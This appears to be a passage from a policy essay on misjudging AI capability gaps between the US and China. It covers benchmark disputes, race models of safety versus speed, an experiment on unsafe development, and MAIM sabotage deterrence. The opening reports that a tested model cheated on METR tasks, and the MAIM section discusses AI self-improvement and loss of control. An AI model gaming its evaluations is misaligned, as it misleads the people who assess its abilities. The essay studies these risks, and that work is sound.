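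METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI shared. A foreign government that knew only one of the three estimates could misjudge the model's time horizon by a factor of more than 20.

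The choice of tests also affects how capable a rival's model appears. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. By DeepSeek's own results, it matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one set of competition mathematics, but on a non-public test of abstract reasoning, DeepSeek V4 scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent.

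Estimates of another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also differed widely. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), reported that it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. A week after K3's announcement, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it failed in all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of software break-in, while the best models averaged 20 successes. Both results could be right, since a model can be good at most things and weak at attacking software.

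Estimates of the gap between AI models can be too low or too high. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testers who run open models through outside companies may get worse results than the models can produce, which would exaggerate the gap.

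### How large the gaps seem to be

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months on tests of hacking skill, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, is a cyber gap of six to seven months in October 2026. The table adds two estimates comparing Chinese and American models.

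| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 on average (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, five subjects | 8 |

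The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between Chinese and American models. Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and OpenAI and Google have released open-weight ones. If every Chinese company stopped publishing its weights, open models would fall further behind closed ones, but Chinese models would be no less capable. The two gaps are similar at present because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

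Even a careful estimate of a lag in months can change quickly. In the data behind Edwards and Emberson's estimate, the Chinese model GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5, which was eight months older. Kimi K2.6 came out two weeks later and scored less than two points higher, but it was only about five months behind, because the leading closed models had not passed its score until November 2025. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from below GPT-5's score to above GPT-5.5's.

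Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the best American model led by 2.7 percent in March and that the gap had "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The Chinese state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 percent.

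The same lead in capability can produce a small or large gap between two models' percentage scores, depending on how hard the tasks are. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solves 95 percent of some easy tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve 99.6 percent, a difference of less than 5 points. If DeepSeek V4 solves half of some harder tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent, a difference of 43 points.

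Estimates of the present gap also don't show how much of China's progress depends on the United States. Chinese labs can train their models on the output of American ones, a method called distillation. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the American advantage in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. By the same estimate, distillation reduces that lead by about half. The evidence for this is scarce, but the remaining 6.5 months would be close to the gap Epoch AI measured.

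In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a government considering a slowdown needs to know what China could do without distilling American models. American companies have recently made distillation harder. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall nine months behind.

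### The reaction to DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival the best American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for only $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. It also reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment, and that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion.

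Few Americans had heard of DeepSeek before this, so part of the shock corrected an underestimate. R1 also came close to the best models anyone could test. It scores 139 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 141 for o3-mini, which OpenAI released 11 days later. But OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, in December 2024, which scored 147 when the company released it in April 2025. Someone who compared R1 only with released models would have thought China was closer to the United States than it was.

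The reaction to R1 resembled the one after Sputnik, when Americans drew conclusions about missile numbers from a single satellite launch. R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could build an efficient model with few chips, but much weaker evidence that China would soon take the lead. The price of one training run leaves out earlier experiments, staff and chips that a company already owns, so it is a poor guide to what a rival would have to spend to catch up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

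The fall in share prices is weak evidence of fear of China, because investors may have concluded that AI companies would need fewer Nvidia chips, which would have hurt Nvidia even if DeepSeek had been American. The political reaction is clearer evidence. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 proved the race was very competitive and that President Trump had been right to rescind his predecessor's order on AI. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford-based institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people in Washington have never recovered from the shock and still suspect China of having a hidden advantage that benchmarks don't capture.

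### Whether China is racing to build general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Many American officials and executives believe China is racing to build it first. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

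Transformer, a publication about AI policy, sets out the evidence against the belief that China is racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. Chinese companies also invest far less than American ones. Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI.

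However, there is some evidence that China does want to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it. In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, and its five-year plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The publication Transformer interprets this wording as cautious, which seems right, but the plan does at least include AGI as a goal.

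The evidence against a race is stronger for the present than for the future. Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips as much as a lack of interest, and the Chinese government might choose differently if it had more chips. A secret programme would also be hard to detect from public plans, although one large enough to matter would need data centres and chips that are hard to hide. On balance, some Chinese companies seem to be pursuing AGI while the state has other priorities. An American official who believes that Beijing is running a crash programme is therefore probably wrong about its intentions, and could overestimate its future strength as a result, as American analysts did with Soviet bombers and missiles.

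### Who gains from a strong rival and who from a weak one

Fear of China has helped AI companies get contracts and avoid regulation. Palantir and Scale AI both warned of Chinese progress while seeking more military spending on AI. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period and Scale won one for $249 million. In 2024, a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a widely read essay that the free world's survival was at stake, and then started an investment fund that mainly invests in energy companies, chips and data centres.

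Companies can use a small gap between American and Chinese AI to argue either for or against export controls. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and has called the American controls misguided. Claiming that Chinese hardware has nearly caught up helps its case, because the controls then seem pointless. Anthropic wants tighter controls, which would also weaken its Chinese competitors. It argues that Chinese labs are close only because of their talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. It can therefore treat a small gap as a reason to close the loopholes and a large one as evidence that the controls work.

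Others gain when a rival looks weak. People who want the United States to slow AI development have a reason to emphasize a comfortable lead, and the ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours articles both make this kind of argument. Officials who designed the export controls would like them to look effective. CAISI tests Chinese models under President Trump's AI plan, and its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to secure American leadership. That might encourage CAISI to find American models superior, though British testers helped produce the similar result for Kimi K3.

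Chinese developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their capabilities. DeepSeek and Moonshot can attract customers by reporting near-parity with American models. But TheWhiteBox's *US China war guide for 2026 part two* quotes Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, as saying that the gap may be widening. Understating its progress might help a company argue for more chips at home or avoid further American restrictions, though Tang may also be right. These motives are a reason to look for independent tests, which exist for released models but hardly at all for unreleased ones.

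### Whether Washington overestimates or underestimates China

Qian makes the most detailed case that Washington overestimates China. She thinks people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and a few examples for the whole country. Well-known researchers have returned to China, for instance, but of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace advanced chips. Chinese labs have no great advantage in data either, since they train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

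The difference in money and computing power supports Qian. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Qian also points out that Chinese models have consistently trailed on benchmarks, while commentators have kept announcing that China is about to catch up. No American she asked could say how large a lead would be enough. If fear determines the answer, better measurements may not change anyone's mind.

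The argument that Washington underestimates China relies on a broader definition of capability. *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that the two countries compete in several areas, including robots, factories and the spread of their technology abroad, and that a lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in another. It adds that the best Chinese models are already almost as good as American ones for drafting text or routine programming. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, argues that Chinese factories using AI produce data that improves later models. Export controls on chips were not designed to stop this. Gul adds that China has dozens of strong developers, so an analyst who watches only the most famous one may miss the next advance.

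Observers can also underestimate a rival whose models are cheap to run. AISI estimates that a long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 97 percent of the time. Extra attempts don't help if the model lacks a skill that the attack requires.

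Qian would reply that cheap models and industrial data matter little to who builds the most powerful AI. This seems largely correct for a government deciding whether it can safely slow down, and Washington probably overestimates China in that respect. But a government defending its networks needs to know what Chinese models can do, however far ahead the American ones are. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. The American lead was large, but one success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

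## AI developers who trade safety for speed: models and an experiment

An AI company that overestimates its rivals may decide that it doesn't have time to test a new model for months before release, and so take a risk that it would have avoided with a better estimate. Researchers study this problem with models of technology races, in which competitors try to be first to build a powerful technology. These differ from the arms races that Richardson described, in which rivals accumulated weapons that already existed.

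The atomic bomb is the usual historical example. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared the weapon might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Scientists showed this was improbable but remained worried until after the first test in July 1945.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, and several later models build on it. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and an upper limit, μ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability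 1.4 and safety 0.6 scores 0.8 and beats a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.7. The chance of disaster is then 40 percent.

A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival wins safely. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

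The upper limit μ determines how much capability matters compared with caution. If μ is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions can beat any completely safe rival, however capable. If μ is 10, skipping precautions rarely makes up for a lack of capability.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how safe the teams would be in equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing its own safety. The answer depends on what the teams know. In the table, *n* is the number of teams, *x* is a team's own capability, and Δ is how far the leader's capability exceeds the second team's. Safety is capped at 1, even where a formula gives a larger number.

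| What each team knows | Equilibrium safety |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | μ/(*en*) |
| Only its own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* for the leader |

The formula for the first case comes from weighing a higher chance of winning against a higher chance of disaster. Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1 and enmity is 1. Both teams are completely safe, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which is worth about 0.01. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, it now has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains overall by lowering its safety. As safety falls, winning is worth less, so the gain shrinks until it equals the loss when safety reaches 0.5.

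A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the more capable it is, because a strong team will probably win without taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, only the size of the lead matters. At enmity 1, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, the highest level at which a rival that takes no precautions can't overtake it.

Suppose μ is 2, enmity is 1 and two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 0.8. If the teams know neither capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.7 and wins. If both capabilities are public, it chooses 0.6. The next table gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities that two teams might have.

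| Enmity | Upper limit μ | No information | Own capability only | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from knowledge.

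Public information is often the most dangerous because it shows teams when a race is close. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader takes risks if its rival is nearly as strong. When μ is 10, the chance that both teams have a capability below 1 is 1 percent, but the chance that their capabilities are within 1 of each other is 19 percent.

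The last row of the table shows an exception. With μ at 0.5, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.33 if it doesn't know its rival's capability, but it can choose a much higher level if it knows it has a large lead. So when enmity is low and corner-cutting matters more than capability, public information can be less dangerous than private information.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, enmity 1 and μ at 2, the risks are 60, 67 and 67 percent. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams lowers the risk because a weak winner becomes less likely. With μ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers it from 1.3 to 0.5 percent.

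The case without any information is also the least realistic. Armstrong and colleagues defended it by saying that organizations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. That was more plausible in 2013 than it is now, when companies release better models every few months.

### When luck also decides the race

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, think research is less predictable, so they added luck. In their model, a state that outscores its rival by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). The number *m*, called decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 wins 73 percent of the time when *m* is 5 and 98 percent of the time when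 *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the earlier one.

Luck makes cutting corners less attractive. Suppose two states are equally capable, know it, and have enmity 1. Without luck, neither would take any precautions and disaster would be certain. Luck raises their equilibrium safety to 2/*m*, up to a maximum of 1, so they take no risks if *m* is 2 or less. The chance of disaster is 50 percent when *m* is 4 and 80 percent when *m* is 10.

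Learning a rival's capability can therefore make the race safer, by revealing a wide gap, or more dangerous, by revealing a narrow one. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness (*m*) is high. In their main illustration, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, private information is more dangerous than public information when *m* is below 6 and less dangerous when it is above 6. When *m* is 6, a developer with a lead of 0.2 wins 77 percent of the time.

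The difference between private and public information isn't always large when decisiveness is high. With the same values and no luck at all, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in both cases. If the states don't even know their own capability, the risk is only 20 percent.

Decisiveness is hard to measure in a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is high when a new technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers still have to find an idea that works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible. The American project then grew rapidly, with less attention to safety.

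Leading AI developers mostly improve on methods they already have, which suggests that decisiveness is fairly high. But no company has yet turned a lead of a few months into a lasting victory. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that top AI labs regularly published capabilities results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to the earlier model's prediction. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how much the labs would have invested without rivals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

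They also offer historical cases. South Africa secretly developed nuclear weapons and had built its first by 1979. Its rivals didn't know how far behind they were, and no race followed. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil knew they were far behind the nuclear powers and chose not to race. These cases fit the model but have other plausible explanations, such as pressure from the superpowers and the cost of a weapons programme.

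Both models so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's safety matters, since several AI developers may deploy dangerous systems. Suppose two states know nothing about their capabilities, luck plays no part, enmity is 1 and μ is 2. If only the winner's safety matters, both states are completely safe. If both contribute equally to overall safety, each chooses a safety level of only 0.5, because its own choice now determines only half of overall safety. The risk of disaster rises from 0 to 50 percent.

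### What a false belief does

In both models, a team that doesn't know its rival's capability still knows the correct probability of each possible value. The models therefore cover uncertainty about a rival but not false beliefs. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as one of their historical cases, but it rested on a large overestimate of Soviet capability, which their model doesn't represent.

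The equations can still be used to calculate the effect of an error. Suppose capabilities are treated as public knowledge, enmity is 1, luck plays no part, and the leader is ahead by 0.6. If it judges its lead correctly, it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster. If it overestimates its rival and thinks its lead is only 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 to hold off a challenge its rival couldn't make. It still wins, but the chance of disaster doubles to 80 percent.

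If the leader underestimates its rival and thinks it is ahead by 0.9, it chooses safety of 0.9. Its score is then lower than that of a rival without precautions, so it can lose. In equilibrium, a laggard at enmity 1 takes no precautions, because it expects to lose anyway and values a rival's success no more than a disaster. If the laggard wins without precautions, disaster is certain. If the laggard notices the leader's mistake, it can raise its own safety to just under 0.3 and still win, which reduces the risk to about 70 percent.

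| Leader's estimate of its lead (true lead 0.6) | Safety it chooses | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Leader | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Leader | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Laggard | 70–100% |

Both kinds of error increase the danger here, but slightly overestimating the rival does much less harm than slightly underestimating it. A leader that overestimates its rival and thinks it is ahead by 0.55 raises the risk from 40 to 45 percent. A leader that underestimates its rival and thinks it is ahead by 0.65 loses the race, and the winner may take no precautions. If luck also affected the outcome, the risk would change more gradually, since an overly cautious leader would still have some chance of winning.

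For the same reason, a leader that is unsure of its lead may act as if its rival were strong. Suppose it thinks a lead of 0.4 and a lead of 0.6 are equally likely. Choosing a safety level of 0.4 guarantees victory and is worth 0.4, while choosing 0.6 wins only half the time and is worth 0.3. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60 percent whichever lead it has. If it knew its lead, the chance would average 50 percent.

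Repeated errors in one direction can have a large effect on risk. With two teams, enmity 1 and μ at 2, the average disaster risk is 42 percent under public information. It would rise to 67 percent if every leader believed its lead was half its true size. The risk is 33 percent when teams know only their own capability, so believing false information about a rival can be more dangerous than having none.

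A laggard's mistakes can also matter. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. By the equilibrium formulas, the leader chooses safety of 0.6 and the laggard 0.3, and the leader wins. If the laggard underestimates the leader and thinks the gap is only 0.1, it lowers its safety to 0.1 and wins, which raises the chance of disaster from 40 percent to 90 percent. If it overestimates the leader and thinks the gap is 0.5, it raises its safety to 0.5 and loses, as it would have anyway, so this mistake is harmless, although overestimating a rival is dangerous when a leader does it.

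These examples assume that each competitor is certain of its estimate and that its rival doesn't correct that estimate. If American developers share Washington's exaggerated view of China, they are probably closer to the leader who thinks its lead is 0.2. But companies often know more about their rivals than officials do, and an American company's closest competitor is usually another American company.

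### Laggards that would rather gamble than wait

In the models above, a known wide gap is reassuring because the laggard has little chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), reaches a different result by letting competitors wait. Each competitor can advance through three levels of knowledge and can see the other's level. In every period, a competitor can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, a weaker version it understands better, or nothing. A competitor at the highest level can no longer cause a disaster.

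A simplified example shows why a laggard might not wait. Suppose its best technology has a 9 percent chance of winning the race, an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster and an 80 percent chance of achieving nothing, in which case it loses. It is also sure to lose if it waits. Winning has a payoff of 0 and a disaster has a payoff of −100. If losing has a payoff of −50, the laggard waits, because deploying has an average payoff of −51 (11 percent of −100 plus 80 percent of −50). If greater enmity lowers the payoff of losing to −80, the laggard deploys, because deploying then averages −75.

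If the laggard catches up, it understands the technology better and can deploy a safer system that performs as well. Stafford and colleagues find that this makes a close race less dangerous than one with a clear leader when enmity is high and the laggard's existing technology has a reasonable chance of success. If enmity is only moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up and both sides begin to deploy.

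Stafford and colleagues don't model mistakes about a rival's knowledge, but their example suggests how such a mistake could matter. Suppose defeat is a loss of 80 and the laggard would have an even chance of winning safely if it waited. Waiting then has an expected loss of 40, while deploying now has an expected loss of 11 plus 80 percent of 40, or 43. The laggard would wait if it estimated its chances correctly, but it would deploy immediately if it overestimated the leader and thought waiting meant certain defeat. Overestimating a leader can therefore make a laggard give up or make it reckless, depending on how much it hates losing and how well its present technology works.

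In their model, safety research can also make a disaster more likely overall. With enmity at 0.3, both competitors always deploy the most powerful version if doing so carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster, and they hold back from it if the risk is above about 20 percent. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent can therefore have this effect, because competitors start using a technology they had avoided. These calculations use the safest equilibrium available, so real competitors might do worse. A developer might also stop holding back because it wrongly thought its system had become safer.

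### Whether rivals would pause

Some researchers and public figures want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that stopping could be in each country's interest, despite the common objection that any country that stopped would lose to one that continued.

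In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing increases a state's chance of winning, but a winner that has raced causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win. A safe victory is worth 1. In the harshest version of the race, a safe defeat is worth 0, and both states lose *C* in a catastrophe, where *C* can be far greater than the value of winning.

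Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is rational in more cases when there is more "technological uncertainty", which they describe as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. For two equally capable states with uncertainty set to 0.1, their formulas make a pause worthwhile for each state if the other also pauses and *C* is above 1.6. If the other state races, pausing is worthwhile only if *C* is above 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

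But in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds superintelligence. The formula therefore represents luck in who wins, not doubt about feasibility. Its settings of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to decisiveness of 10 and 5 in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, and the result supports that model's finding that luck makes a race less intense. If superintelligence had only a 50 percent chance of being possible, the expected gains and dangers would both halve, and the choice between racing and pausing would stay the same unless racing had drawbacks of its own.

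The states also know the capability gap between them. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause easier, as Armstrong and colleagues' model would suggest. They don't test this, but their formulas can be used to calculate the effect of a false belief. Suppose the uncertainty setting is 0.1 and one state is ahead by 0.3, which gives it a 95 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. If *C* is 1, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard then has an 18 percent chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is about 3 percent. If the leader overestimates its rival and thinks they are equal, it races too, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 15 percent.

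An error by the laggard can have the opposite effect. If *C* is 3, a laggard that knows it is behind by 0.3 will race even if the leader pauses, because racing is its only real chance of winning. If it underestimates the leader and thinks the two are equal, it is willing to pause too, and if both pause there is no catastrophe. In this model, the race is safer when each side is optimistic about its own position. That is nearly the reverse of the bargaining models of war, in which optimism on both sides makes a settlement impossible.

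The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and the 15 percent figure is a rough estimate based partly on surveys of AI researchers. The model also leaves out how one state would know that the other had paused.

### An experiment on falling behind

In all these models, competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each player represented a company in a technology race against one other player.

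In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit of the game's currency. If both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

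The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner that had chosen unsafely half the time had a 30 percent chance. Tied players faced the same risk.

The prize gave players a strong incentive to choose unsafe. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60 percent, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 each. If one of them switched to unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize and earn about 103 on average, after allowing for the risk. But if both always chose unsafe, each would average 27. With a maximum risk of 90 percent they would average 7, and with 10 percent they would average 61, slightly more than if both always chose safe.

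After the first round, players chose unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose unsafe less often with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but found no difference. They had also predicted that players' attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose unsafe, but found no significant effect.

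The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing some of the results. Players in it were significantly less safe than the others. However, 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of players in the 60 percent group, so the groups differed in nationality as well as in the size of the risk. The difference in safety was no longer significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

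The strongest of the other patterns the researchers found was that players tended to choose unsafe after their opponent had done so. When a player's own last choice had been safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe, enough to turn an even chance into about 65 percent. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for such differences, the ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

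The evidence that falling behind made players reckless, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. In one version of the analysis, when both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead went with odds of an unsafe choice about a quarter lower, a result that barely reached statistical significance. When the player had just chosen unsafe and the opponent safe, being further ahead went with slightly higher odds of another unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these are associations, because each choice depended on everything earlier in the game.

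The experiment doesn't test misperception, because players could see each other's choices, progress and risk. Its results may still be relevant to misperception if people react to what they think a rival is doing. A company that wrongly believes its competitor is cutting corners on safety might cut corners too. That would be an error about the rival's conduct more than its capability, though a company might infer conduct from capability when a competitor releases a strong model unexpectedly early.

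There are also good reasons to doubt that firms would behave like these players. A setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could also harm the rival and the public. The players were individuals risking a few pounds in a game of about nine rounds. A company has many people who can object to a decision, and may face lawsuits, regulators and the loss of its reputation, but it also has far more to gain. The experiment shows that a large prize for finishing first can lead people to accept substantial risks. A version that gave some players false reports of their rival's progress could test whether overestimating a rival makes people take more risks, and whether players who are ahead react differently from those who are behind, as the models suggest.

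## Threats and sabotage when AI progress is hard to observe

A developer that fears falling behind may cut corners on safety, and a government with the same fear can also try to sabotage the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could keep any state from gaining dominance through AI. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

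*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, ends by asking why states weren't yet visibly threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from export controls. The case for and against MAIM therefore rests on argument and simulation rather than past examples.

### What MAIM would deter

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter states from building AI so powerful that its owner could dominate everyone else. They think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. Even if this made research only ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. A state that kept control of the resulting AI could impose its will on rivals, and a state that lost control could cause a disaster that reached them too. Even a friendly state could lose control,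 so its allies would also have reason to worry about its progress.

The threatened sabotage could escalate from espionage and covert interference to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it. They believe that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, and that those powers only need to recognize this.

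MAIM can keep the peace only if each side can detect a rival's bid for dominance before it succeeds and distinguish it from the ordinary commercial use of a data centre. Each side must also know that its rival is ready to use sabotage and roughly what would provoke that sabotage. Otherwise, it might mistake a limited cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war.

Despite its name, MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr points out that Cold War stability came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state must strike before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM therefore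 has much in common with preventive war, including the intelligence problem that the United States faced with Iraq in 2003.

### False alarms and missed warnings

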